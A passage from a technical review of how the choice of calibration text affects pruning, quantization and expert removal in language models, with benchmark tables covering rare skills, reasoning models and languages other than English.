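| Full IGSP | 57.1% |
| Equal mixture of real text | 58.8% |

The filters alone were no better than Self-Cal, so dividing the text by skill was the most important part. The division alone gained only 2.5 points over Self-Cal, and adding the filters gained another 7.9. The two seem to work together, perhaps because a model asked for maths problems often writes repetitive or unsuitable ones. On Qwen, full IGSP had a total of 75.8%, slightly above the 74.0% for the mixture of real text.

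Xu and colleagues took the four categories from the tests they planned to run. IGSP uses no questions from those tests, but its users must list in advance the skills that matter. Skills outside the list get no text of their own. This is a serious limitation for rare behaviours, because nobody can write a prompt for a behaviour they haven't thought of. Xu and colleagues left other languages and safety behaviour for later work.

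### More text or different text

A larger sample might seem to be the obvious remedy, but most studies find that the benefits soon level off. Williams and Aletras pruned LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT and found that perplexity fell from about 55 with one sequence of C4 to 11.1 with 128. Using 512 instead of 128 raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points. Three more recent studies of other pruning methods agree:

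| Study | Sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ARMOR* | 16 to 128 | Perplexity changed by less than 1% |
| *GPrune-LLM* (2026) | 128 to 2,048 from each collection | Average accuracy stayed between 45.7% and 46.7% |
| *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) | 128 to 256 | Perplexity on C4 fell from 19.5 to 19.1 for a small Llama model |

*GPrune-LLM* tuned its pruning for longer when it had fewer calibration sequences, which partly made up for the smaller sample. In *NIRVANA*, Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025) choose the sequences that change the model's outputs least after pruning, and say that the quality of the result then depends little on how many sequences they use.

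None of these comparisons measured rare behaviours separately. Perplexity and average accuracy depend mostly on common patterns, which a small sample already contains. A kind of text that makes up 0.1% of a collection will usually be missing from 128 random passages but has an 87% chance of appearing among 2,048. Performance on that kind of text could therefore change with more than 128 passages, even if the overall curve looks flat.

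But a larger random sample would help such behaviours only up to a point. It will include the rare text, but that text will still make up only about 0.1% of the passages. If the sample doubles and its composition stays the same, every input norm in Wanda's score grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the ranking of the weights doesn't change. A mixture can increase the share of rare text, for example by raising code from almost nothing to a quarter of the calibration set.

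A mixture can't do this for every rare behaviour at once. Divided equally among 1,000 behaviours, the usual 262,144 tokens would give each about 262, roughly a long paragraph. Xu and colleagues tested four broad skills, so their results don't show whether such small amounts would be enough. Tripling the share of any one skill relative to the others improved that skill but reduced LLaMA's total by three to five points.

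### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so they spend most of their time processing text they have just written. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) notes that calibration text usually resembles a model's inputs instead. *OBC-Prune* (2026) argues that calibrating on C4 therefore measures the importance of weights almost entirely on computation that the model doesn't perform while reasoning.

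In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to remove half the weights from a 7-billion-weight reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They calibrated with 128 sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, eight times the usual length. When the calibration text was general, the model still answered 89.4% of GSM8K's school problems correctly, a drop of 3.3 points. On harder tests it lost more than ten points, and its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell to 24.2%, so an evaluation that used only easy problems would have missed most of the damage.

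Calibrating on maths problems with human-written solutions raised scores on the harder maths tests by 7 to 8 points compared with general text. It did not help on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, where the model scored 24.4%, compared with 26.6% for general text. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the difference means little.

Calibrating with the model's own solutions to the same maths problems raised the GPQA score to 35.1%. The solutions contained no science lessons, so the model seems to have kept a way of working that it uses in several subjects. Removing the chain of thought from these solutions eliminated the benefit. Wrong solutions were almost as useful as correct ones, averaging 40.6% over three hard tests compared with 41.3%. Whether calibration text exercises the model's reasoning apparently matters more than whether that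 reasoning is right.

Calibrating on problems that the original model solved at most half the time also gave better results than using problems it always solved, by 6.3 points on AIME and 8.6 on GPQA. The harder problems had longer solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate difficulty. In a separate test, though, solutions of medium length did better on average than the shortest or longest ones. The AIME figures come from only 60 problems, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

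Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLMs to LRMs*, found a similar pattern when they removed whole layers or narrowed the layers of two models, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason. For both, text from the model's own training data worked best. General text preserved performance on simple tasks but left scores near zero on demanding ones. In this comparison, though, they also retrained the pruned models on the same text, so some of the benefit may have come from relearning lost skills rather than from choosing better parts to remove.

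## Calibration text for quantization, and languages other than English

Quantization methods also use calibration text, but a poor choice usually does less harm than in pruning, because quantization keeps every weight, only less precisely. In the two-input neuron from the first section, removing the weight of 0.9 made the output wrong by 4.5 when unusual text raised the input to 5. Rounding that weight to 4 bits instead, with levels spread evenly from −1 to 1, changes it by at most 0.067, because the levels are 0.133 apart. With the same input, the output changes by at most 0.33.

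With 3 bits the output could be wrong by up to 0.71, and with 2 bits by up to 1.67. The choice of calibration text should therefore matter more at very low precision, but most published tests don't go below 4 bits.

### What the sample decides

To store numbers in $b$ bits, a program needs a range and a spacing between levels. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DuQuant*, use a standard rule for a set of values $X$:

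$$X_q = \operatorname{clamp}\!\left(\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{X}{\Delta}\right) + z,\ 0,\ 2^b - 1\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max(X) - \min(X)}{2^b - 1}, \qquad z = -\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{\min(X)}{\Delta}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the spacing between levels, $z$ is the level that represents zero, and the clamp moves anything outside the range to the nearest end. A single extreme value can stretch the range and make the rounding too coarse for the other values. In one of the first layers of LLaMA2-7B, Lin and colleagues found an activation of about 1,400 on just one token. If the other values for that token lay between −1 and 1, the 4-bit levels would be about 93 apart and those values would all round to zero. Their method prevents this with rotations like those used in the tests of rare facts under 4-bit activations.

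The range of the weights is known without any sample text, but the range of the activations depends on the input. The program must either measure the activation range for each input or fix it in advance from the calibration set. A fixed range will cut off any larger values that unusual text produces. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues say in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) that fixing the range typically greatly reduces accuracy and that measuring it for each input is preferable.

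Calibration text also affects the weights, as in GPTQ's corrections. AWQ, another common method, uses this text to find the input channels with the largest average activations, then scales up their weights before rounding to reduce their relative error. Programs that make GGUF files, which many people use to run models on their own computers, often compute an "importance matrix" from the activations on a sample text and use it to store important weights more accurately.

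A sample can also determine how many bits each part of the model gets. PyTorchKR's *LookAtMyQuant* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes a tool that compresses one piece of a model at a time and measures how far the output probabilities move from the original's (the KL divergence). The tool then picks a format for each piece to minimize the total damage at a given file size. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small model, storing one matrix of 400,000 weights at 3 bits per weight did about as much damage as compressing the last 20 layers. The tool's version of that model had a KL divergence of 0.012, compared with 0.160 for a standard 4-bit file of the same size.

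### Nonsense as calibration text

In *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that the choice of calibration text hardly matters. They quantized six models with GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits, and with SmoothQuant, which stores both weights and activations in 8 bits. They calibrated on either ordinary text from RedPajama or random punctuation marks.

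With GPTQ, calibrating on punctuation clearly damaged OPT 6.7B, which belongs to an older family of models from which researchers had learned much of what they knew about quantization. The other five models (three generations of Llama, Mistral 7B and Command-R 35B) did about as well with punctuation as with real text. Nonsense calibration text harms pruning more, as Bandari and colleagues found when they calibrated Wanda on random letters and digits.

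Paglieri and colleagues calibrated on the questions and answers of two benchmarks and found no significant gain on those benchmarks. They also calibrated on one set of sentences translated into many languages, then tested the models in English. At 4 bits, calibrating on most languages with non-Latin alphabets severely damaged OPT but barely changed the newer models.

Their explanation is that OPT has larger extreme activations, in places that vary with the input language. The newer models have similar activation patterns for every kind of text, so even an unusual sample reveals the same important channels. They attribute the improvement to how developers trained the newer models.

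These tests measured perplexity on English Wikipedia articles and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. The results are strong evidence that 4-bit quantization preserves common English abilities with almost any calibration sample. They don't show whether it preserves coding ability, knowledge of obscure facts or writing in other languages. In pruning, scores on commonsense questions did not reveal the loss of coding ability.

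### Below 4 bits

Few studies have varied only the calibration text at lower precision. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, made 4-bit, 3-bit and 2-bit GGUF files of Llama 3.3 70B, with importance matrices computed from the same text in English, Norwegian or Malayalam. The bit labels are approximate, since the smallest file's size works out to about 2.8 bits per weight. They tested all the files in English and Norwegian.

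The language of the importance matrix made no significant difference, even in the smallest files. Two of the 2-bit results on free-form English questions were significant before correcting for the number of comparisons, but not after. The test could have missed a small effect, because a model that gets 80% of 2,000 questions right can score nearly two percentage points higher or lower by chance. Borgersen and Goodwin also didn't test the models in Malayalam, and they limited multiple-choice answers to a single token, so those answers can't show whether a model writes worse Norwegian after quantization.

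Developers of very small quantized models now sometimes calibrate on text from the kind of work they expect the model to do. According to PyTorchKR's *Nari Labs, 에이전트 세션으로 보정한 3비트 이하 양자화 NariQ 공개* (2026), earlier models quantized to 3 bits or fewer scored almost as well as the original on short tasks such as AIME problems, but much worse on agent tasks that required more than 100 tool calls. Nari Labs therefore calibrated Qwen3.8-27B on text that the original model had written during coding-agent sessions.

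At 3.0 and 2.5 bits, the new files matched the original within the margin of error on long agent tasks. At 2.0 bits, the model scored 7.3 points lower than the original on DeepSWE, one of those agent benchmarks, and 11.7 points lower on AIME. This fits the finding that reasoning models perform better after pruning when the calibration text contains their own reasoning. But Nari Labs also changed the quantity that its method minimises, so the new text may not be the only cause of these results.

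### What current benchmarks can miss

In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (August 2026), Migdał tested how far ordinary users could shrink the same model. The original is 55 GB. A 17 GB version with 4-bit weights matched it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and did about as well on GPQA Diamond and on IFBench, a test of following instructions. A 10.7 GB version with 2-bit weights matched the original on IFBench but scored slightly lower on GPQA and clearly lower on Terminal-Bench. On tasks that both versions solved, the 2-bit version wrote about a quarter more tokens.

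The 1-bit version, at 6.2 GB, scored around chance on GPQA Diamond, and did worse with longer reasoning. Yet Unsloth, which makes these files, reports that a 1-bit file of this size picks the same most likely next token as the original about 72% of the time. The original used around 8,000 tokens of reasoning on a GPQA question at its highest setting, so disagreeing 28% of the time would mean more than 2,000 different choices in one answer. Many of those would be harmless changes of wording, but a single wrong step can make the rest of the reasoning wrong.

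These benchmarks measure rare behaviours poorly. If 1% of a model's work depends on some unusual skill, a test with 89 tasks will include about one that needs it. At a pass rate of 70%, the overall score also has a 95% margin of error of nearly ten points in each direction, though comparing two versions on the same tasks narrows it somewhat.

The benchmarks also test the kind of work that developers now try to protect. Unsloth says it refined its latest calibration text for agentic coding, chat and multilingual use, and Nari Labs used coding sessions for calibration. A good score on a coding benchmark is therefore good evidence about coding, but weaker evidence about abilities that neither the calibration text nor the benchmark covers. For example, the losses of rare facts under 4-bit activations would hardly show up on Terminal-Bench.

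### Quantized models in different languages

Languages are convenient for studying rare behaviours because the amount of training text varies enormously between them and researchers can ask the same questions in each. Marchisio and colleagues quantized four multilingual chat models with 8 to 103 billion weights and tested them in up to 23 languages. They used 128 English samples where GPTQ or SmoothQuant needed calibration text.

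Storing the weights in 8 bits barely changed the scores. With 4-bit weights, a model with 35 billion weights lost an average of 0.4% of its original score in European languages written in the Latin alphabet, and 1.5% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Those averages cover knowledge questions, translation and answering in the right language. The losses were much larger on mathematical word problems, where the same model lost 13.1% of its score in languages other than English, compared with 2.2% in English.

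Languages with less text in mC4, a multilingual web collection, tended to lose more. The amount of text explained 24% of the variation between languages at 8 bits and 63% at the coarsest 4-bit setting. However, the comparison covers only nine languages, and mC4 stands in for training data that the developers have not released. Three of the four languages with non-Latin scripts also have less text in mC4 than any of the five with Latin scripts, so the results can't separate the effect of script from the effect of the amount of text.

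English calibration text can't be the only reason compressed models lose more outside English. Marchisio and colleagues compressed two of the models with methods that need no calibration text, and at 4 bits these models also lost more on average in other languages. The details of the rounding also clearly mattered. In the largest model, giving every group of 128 weights its own scale, instead of using one scale per column, reduced the average loss from 3.3% to 1.4% for non-Latin scripts and from 1.9% to 0.6% for Latin ones.

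Human raters found more damage than automatic tests detected, but the study's headline comparison overstates the gap. The study reports a 1.7% drop in Japanese on automatic tests and a 16.0% drop in native speakers' ratings, but these figures are on different scales. The 16.0% means that raters preferred the 4-bit model's answer to the original's in 42% of comparisons, which is 16% below the 50% expected if the models were equally good. With 150 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the result is only just distinguishable from no change.

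On the same difficult prompts, the average drop in raters' preference was 10.6% for French and Spanish and 10.3% for Japanese and Korean, so these results also don't support the idea that quantization hurts non-Latin scripts most.

### Calibrating quantization in other languages

Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, varied the language of the calibration text while keeping the amount the same. They quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles in ten languages, seven of them African.

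| Version of the model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Igbo | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.33 | 6.51 | 11.01 | 7.65 | 15.82 |
| Plain 4-bit rounding, no calibration | 8.33 | 7.84 | 15.67 | 10.15 | 19.65 |
| GPTQ, English text | 8.30 | 8.73 | 19.00 | 12.70 | 21.62 |
| GPTQ, Swahili text | 9.29 | 9.63 | 23.09 | 18.79 | 24.88 |
| GPTQ, equal shares of ten languages | 8.18 | 7.22 | 14.30 | 9.71 | 18.10 |

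GPTQ calibrated on English was slightly better than plain rounding in English and worse in all nine other languages. One would expect this if GPTQ's corrections fit the weights to English at the expense of everything else, as SparseGPT's corrections may do with web text. But the gain in English was tiny, so this version of GPTQ may not have been working as well as it could.

The mixture of ten languages improved perplexity in all ten, including English. Replacing part of it with code and mathematics lowered the average slightly further, to 17.91. The averages give extra weight to languages that the model predicts badly. Xhosa, with a perplexity of 69 even in the original model, accounts for about a third of the mixture's advantage over English text.

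Calibrating on Swahili text gave worse results than calibrating on English, even for Swahili. Chimoto and colleagues suggest that the Swahili text produced too narrow a range of activations, so larger values were cut off when the model was used. But this explanation doesn't fit their method, because they quantized only the weights and left the activations at 16 bits. The Swahili text was also machine-translated, which may have contributed to the worse results.

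AWQ was much less sensitive to the choice of calibration text, with averages all between 14.5 and 15.0. Among the texts without code or mathematics, text in the same language gave the best or joint-best result for French, Swahili, Chinese and Xhosa. However, the AWQ figures aren't comparable with the others. With English calibration text, the quantized model had a lower perplexity than the original in six languages, including Zulu (10.2 against 13.4). Rounding the weights should not improve a model that much, so the test conditions probably differed.

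The large differences in perplexity mostly did not carry over to task accuracy. Calibrating GPTQ on the ten-language mixture instead of English lowered its average perplexity by 16%. Average accuracy did not change on XNLI, a test of recognizing whether one sentence implies another. It rose by 0.9 points on choosing the ending of a story and by 1.3 points on Global MMLU, a set of knowledge questions. Each average has a standard error of 0.5 to 1.1 points, so neither gain is clearly real.

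Calibrating on Swahili text lowered accuracy on Global MMLU by 4.6 points, the only large effect on any task. A bad choice of calibration text can evidently still hurt a modern model at 4 bits. Swahili is the only African language in XNLI and the story test, so these tests may miss benefits for the languages where perplexity improved most.

LookAtMyQuant's smallest version of Qwen3.8-27B, a 7.2 GB file released in November 2026, was deliberately built to favour English, code and mathematics over other languages. PyTorchKR reports that, according to the file's model card, its outputs in those other languages are further from the original model's than those of a GGUF file of the same size.

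The tool's method makes such a result likely. If the sample text contains no Thai, for example, the tool will measure almost no damage however coarsely it stores a group of vectors representing Thai characters, so it will allocate the bits elsewhere. The reported comparison doesn't show how large the difference is or whether it affects answers.

### Calibrating pruning in other languages

The language of the calibration text matters more in pruning. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, removed half the weights from Llama 3 and Aya 23 models, calibrating with 128 passages of web text in one of seven languages. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B pruned with SparseGPT. The question scores measure how much the words in the model's answers overlap with those in the correct answers, from 0 to 100.

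| Tested language | Perplexity: English text | Perplexity: text in tested language | Questions: original model | Questions: English text | Questions: text in tested language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.0 | 13.0 | 38.3 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Spanish | 17.3 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| German | 14.7 | 12.1 | 26.8 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| Russian | 13.6 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Arabic | 34.4 | 17.2 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
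| Chinese | 23.1 | 17.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Calibrating in the tested language lowered perplexity in every language other than English, and halved it in Arabic. In Swahili, which is not in the question test, it fell from 28.6 to 14.0. The effect on answers was much less consistent. The Arabic score rose from 11% of its original value to 39%, while the Spanish score didn't improve. The Chinese scores were too low from the start to mean much.

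Even when the calibration text matched the language, other languages lost more than English. The pruned model kept 53% of its original question score in English, but only 39% to 44% in Spanish, German, Russian and Arabic. Better perplexity means the pruned model predicts Arabic text more accurately, but it may still have lost much of the knowledge it could once express in Arabic.

Across all the tasks, calibration text in the tested language gave the best result in 26 of 50 comparisons. Kurz and colleagues take this as a sign that matching the language doesn't reliably help. But they compared six or seven calibration languages, so if the choice made no difference, the matching one would be best only about seven or eight times. Matching text was best in 18 of 25 comparisons with SparseGPT and eight of 25 with Wanda, which agrees with SparseGPT's greater sensitivity to calibration text in the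 tests of code and mathematics.

The choice of calibration language can also affect performance in English. On Belebele, a reading test, Llama 3 8B pruned with SparseGPT scored 71.4% in English after calibration on English text and 50.0% after calibration on Chinese. This gap of over 21 points is far larger than any task difference Chimoto and colleagues found at 4 bits.

Kurz and colleagues also examined the internals of the pruned models and found that pruning generally preserved strong language-specific features but did not reliably keep rarely active neurons that respond to one language.

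## Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

Wanda and SparseGPT remove individual weights, but engineers can remove entire experts from a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many of these parallel sub-networks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If an expert specialises in one kind of input, removing it could destroy a rare skill in a single step.

For a token $x$, the router scores every expert and picks the $k$ with the highest scores. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs $f_j(x)$, each multiplied by a gate $g_j(x)$ that depends on the router's score:

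$$y(x) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top-}k(x)} g_j(x)\, f_j(x)$$

Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which reads images as well as text, uses only 8 of the 128 experts in a layer for each token, but all 128 occupy memory. The experts account for about 54 of the model's 58 gigabytes (Kim, 2026, *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*). Removing half of them would let the model's weights fit on a single 40-gigabyte processor.

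### How calibration text ranks the experts

The simplest rule counts how many calibration tokens the router sends to each expert and removes the least used. REAP, which Lasby and colleagues introduced in 2025, also measures how strongly an expert contributes when the router picks it:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\, \lVert f_j(x) \rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of calibration tokens that the router sends to expert $j$, and $\lVert f_j(x) \rVert_2$ is the size of the expert's output.

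In an invented example, a layer has four experts, and two of them handle each token. The calibration text is 1,000 tokens of captions for ordinary photographs, and expert D handles only questions about charts. For simplicity, each expert's output always has the same size.

| Expert | Tokens received | Average gate | Output size | REAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| B | 700 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
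| C | 400 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| D (charts) | 0 | – | – | – |

Expert D has no tokens to average, so a program that starts every score at zero will leave D's score there and remove D first. Yet on a chart question, D might have a gate of 0.7 and an output of size 4, giving a product of 2.8, more than twice the score of any other expert.

If 20 tokens about charts are added to the calibration text, D's REAP score becomes 2.8, the highest in the layer, because REAP averages over only the tokens that D receives. If the average covered all 1,020 tokens, D would score about 0.05 and C about 0.35, so D would still be removed first. A rare skill therefore needs only a few examples to survive under REAP, although a score based on 20 tokens would be unreliable. With an average over all tokens, it needs a substantial share of the text, as it does with Wanda.

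Other methods use different scores. MoNE multiplies how much the router uses an expert by how much the expert's output varies. It then replaces each removed expert with a constant, the expert's average output on the calibration text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, choose the experts to keep one at a time. With $V_e$ the gated outputs of expert $e$ on all the calibration tokens, and $R$ the part of the layer's output that the experts chosen so far do not reproduce, each step adds the expert with the largest gain:

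$$\Delta_e = 2\langle R, V_e \rangle - \lVert V_e \rVert^2$$

This is how much adding the expert reduces the squared error. Because $R$ changes after every choice, an expert's gain falls once another expert with a similar contribution has been chosen. But an expert that is idle during calibration has $V_e = 0$, so its gain is zero at every step. None of these scores measures an expert's value on text that the calibration set leaves out.

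### Charts, mathematics and code

Kim's own method, MAEP, measures how much a layer's output changes when one expert is missing and the router shifts that expert's share to the others. It is more likely to keep experts that matter for text and remove those that mostly process unimportant parts of an image. The default calibration set is 1,000 conversations, mainly about natural photographs.

Removing half of Qwen3-VL's experts in this way lowered its score on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, from 85.3 to 69.6. When Kim replaced 300 of the 1,000 samples with charts, the score rose to 83.5. The score for reading text in images hardly changed (79.7 and 79.4), while the score on MMStar, a broader visual test, rose from 60.2 to 64.3. Using as few as 100 of the original conversations changed the ChartQA score by at most 3.5 points, so the kind of sample mattered more than the number.

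Kim's explanation is that the experts for charts were little used during calibration. Kim's rankings of the experts by their importance for image tokens support this, since the ranking from photographs had almost no correlation with the ranking from charts. For text tokens, the correlation was about 0.5. But the chart samples also came with long written reasoning, which could account for some of the gain and would explain why MMStar improved too.

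Calibration data has just as large an effect on mathematics and code. Li and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a text model that originally solved 89.1% of GSM8K's school maths problems. The pruned model solved 53.1% after calibration on Wikipedia articles and 89.8% after calibration on maths problems. After calibration on programming text, it passed 89.6% of the tasks in HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, compared with 93.3% for the original.

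The choice of method mattered much less once the calibration text matched the task. REAP, with the same maths and code samples, scored 89.5% and 87.8%. These tests measured only the skill that the calibration text covered, so they don't show what other abilities the maths-calibrated model lost.

Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, found the same pattern in three other models. They removed a quarter of the experts with MoNE and tested the models on GSM8K:

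| Model | Original | General web text | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 45.5% | 2.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 37.5% | 24.6% | 37.8% |
| Moonlight | 73.8% | 32.6% | 73.8% |

When calibrated on general text, the same pruned models kept 92% to 97% of their average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests, so the average hid most of the damage, as such averages did in ordinary pruning. Most developers would probably see a smaller recovery, though, because the maths problems came from GSM8K's own training set.

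The calibration text changed which experts MoNE removed. When MoNE removed half the experts, the sets it removed using two samples of general text overlapped by 94% to 96%, depending on the model. The overlap between general text and maths problems was only 65% to 70%, compared with the 50% expected from random selection.

Maths calibration did not always harm other skills. A half-pruned OLMoE, without MoNE's constants, averaged 54.0% on the nine general tests after maths calibration, compared with 51.5% after general calibration. The gain came mainly from knowledge questions. However, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, pruned with the constants, became worse at the general tests.

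### Two general collections with different results

Calibrating on different collections of web text can lead to very different models, even when both collections are broad. Ali and colleagues removed half the experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite twice, calibrating once on C4 and once on Zyda-2. The sets of experts removed overlapped by 86.2%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the model scored 22.95% with C4 and 40.98% with Zyda-2. The original model scored 55.0%, and guessing would score 25%.

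Each run removed 832 of the model's 1,664 experts, so the two selections differed in about 115. Those experts may not account for the whole 18-point gap, because MoNE also calculated its replacement constants from the same text. In OLMoE, Ali and colleagues kept the selection of experts fixed and recalculated the constants from maths problems instead of general text, which lowered the average over the nine tests by 1.0 to 2.8 points. The constants are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although the model, texts and tests differed.

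The score of 22.95% also doesn't prove that the model lost all its knowledge. A half-pruned Moonlight answered "A" to 93% of MMLU questions. For one version of that model, correcting for its preference for certain letters raised the score from 28.7% to 37.7%.

Some of the damage comes from how the pruning is done, as with the pruned intrusion detector. After pruning, the router may still pick a removed expert, so the layer needs a substitute. In the half-pruned OLMoE calibrated on maths, substituting MoNE's constants gave a GSM8K score of 21.6%. Sending the token to the next-best surviving expert instead gave 44.3%, close to the original model's 45.5%.

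Many programs scale up the gate values of the remaining experts to make up for the missing ones. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were not trained with such scaling, and it lowered their scores on the general tests by 0.8 to 8.5 points. Two models that were trained with it did better with it when half their experts were removed.

### Studies in which the text mattered little

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, came to a more reassuring conclusion. They pruned gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts in each layer, by searching for the group of experts that best reproduced each layer's output. With 24 experts left in each layer, more calibration data brought no steady improvement. Broad web text also worked about as well as competition maths problems:

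| Version of gpt-oss-20b | MathQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.5% | 56.3% |
| Pruned with maths problems | 40.8% | 58.5% |
| Pruned with C4 | 38.9% | 61.7% |
| Pruned with a private, broad collection | 40.5% | 61.1% |

When pruning was moderate, calibrating on English text also worked about as well for seven languages as calibrating on text in each language. Under heavier pruning, performance in those languages fell faster when the calibration text was English.

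Oddly, every pruned model in the table beat the original on both tests. The original's MMLU score is also far below the 84.0% that Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) measured in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, where the same model could reason before answering. Salim and colleagues' tests evidently captured only part of what gpt-oss-20b can do, so they could easily have missed a loss of reasoning ability.

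Individual test scores can also change while the average stays steady. When Li and colleagues increased their calibration sample from 64 to 256 Wikipedia passages, the half-pruned Qwen model's average over eight tests barely changed, from 64.3% to 63.8%. Its MMLU score rose from 60.5% to 69.8%, while several other scores fell.

Calibration text had the smallest effect in work that turned a mixture-of-experts model into a dense one. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, kept 8 of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and joined them into a single network without a router. They then distilled the original model into this network with 300 million tokens of text. Changing the subject matter of the calibration text altered final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points.

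That accuracy was measured after distillation, which may have hidden a larger difference. Distillation did hide other differences in the same study, where Kim and colleagues tried five ways of grouping and merging the selected experts. The resulting perplexities differed by a factor of up to three before distillation and were within three points of each other afterwards.

But distillation did not make up for every bad choice of experts. After the same training, the best and worst rules for scoring experts still differed by 5.7 points in average accuracy. Distillation is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the small effect of the calibration text. Testing it would require comparing the same selections of experts before and after distillation.

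The best model after this short training averaged 43.4% on five tests where guessing would give about 30%, so an effect of 1.0 to 1.6 points is around a tenth of its margin over chance. All five tests were multiple choice, and none covered code or longer maths problems.

### Load balancing and weak specialisation

Calibration text can only matter so much if the experts all do similar work, and the usual training method pushes them in that direction. Left alone, a router may send most tokens to a few favourite experts, which leaves others idle and wastes hardware. Developers therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

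$$L_{\text{balance}} = \lambda\, E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i\, \pi_i$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. With 32 experts, the penalty is $\lambda$ if the load is perfectly even and $32\lambda$ if every token goes to the same expert. Salim and colleagues suggest that this penalty forces the router to use less suitable experts, which makes the experts overlap and leaves many of them redundant.

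Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report a penalty strength, $\lambda$, of 0.9 for gpt-oss-20b and about 0.001 for an older model, Mixtral-8x7B. They measured how evenly the router spreads its probability over the experts for a single token by using entropy, which is highest when all experts are equally likely. The entropy was 91% of the maximum in gpt-oss-20b and 74% in Mixtral.

The number of experts may also matter. Kim and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst scoring rules was 7.1 points in a model with 128 experts per layer, 4.3 in one with 64, and 1.6 in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32. Salim and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-20b, so they may have picked a model whose average scores depend unusually little on the choice of experts to remove.

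Weak specialisation can still matter for particular skills. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues describe an expert that receives 3.8% of the tokens in maths text but 2.4% of those in code. Its share over all text is 3.1%, the same as every other expert's, so it would look replaceable in an overall ranking.

Perplexity does not reflect the damage from removing experts in this model either. Removing a quarter of them at random improved perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 126 to 41 but lowered the GSM8K score from 88.9% to 78.5%.

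### Protecting the worst-served domain

To prevent such losses, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues developed MESA, short for minimax expert score allocation. It sorts the calibration text into domains (maths, coding, science, common sense, general knowledge and following instructions) and measures how much each one uses every expert. If $D_d(e)$ is the total router probability that domain $d$ gives to expert $e$, the aim is to find the set $P$ of experts to remove that minimises the largest loss in any domain:

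$$\min_{P}\ \max_{d}\ \frac{\sum_{e \in P} D_d(e)}{\sum_{e} D_d(e)}$$

In the invented four-expert layer, let chart questions form a domain of their own, and use each expert's share of the gates as the measure of use. If one expert has to go, the losses are:

| Expert removed | Loss for photo captions | Loss for chart questions | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 15% | 54% |
| B | 28% | 10% | 28% |
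| C | 18% | 5% | 18% |
| D (charts) | 0% | 70% | 70% |

The minimax rule removes C. A ranking based on the captions alone would remove D.

A real model has too many combinations of experts to check every one. MESA starts from the overall ranking, finds the domain that would lose most, raises the scores of the experts that domain uses, and repeats this 20 times. It keeps the best plan it found.

The results with a quarter of the experts removed were mixed:

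| Model | Test | Original | REAP | MESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.5% | 47.7% | 65.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2025 (maths) | 76.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | GPQA Diamond | 71.2% | 53.5% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | AIME 2025 | 75.6% | 35.6% | 72.2% |

In both models, MESA prevented the collapse in science scores that REAP caused, though with some loss in competition maths on gpt-oss-20b. Giving REAP the same information about domains raised its science score on Gemma only to 58.4%, so the minimax rule itself seems to help. The advantage disappeared when Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed half the experts of a gpt-oss model.

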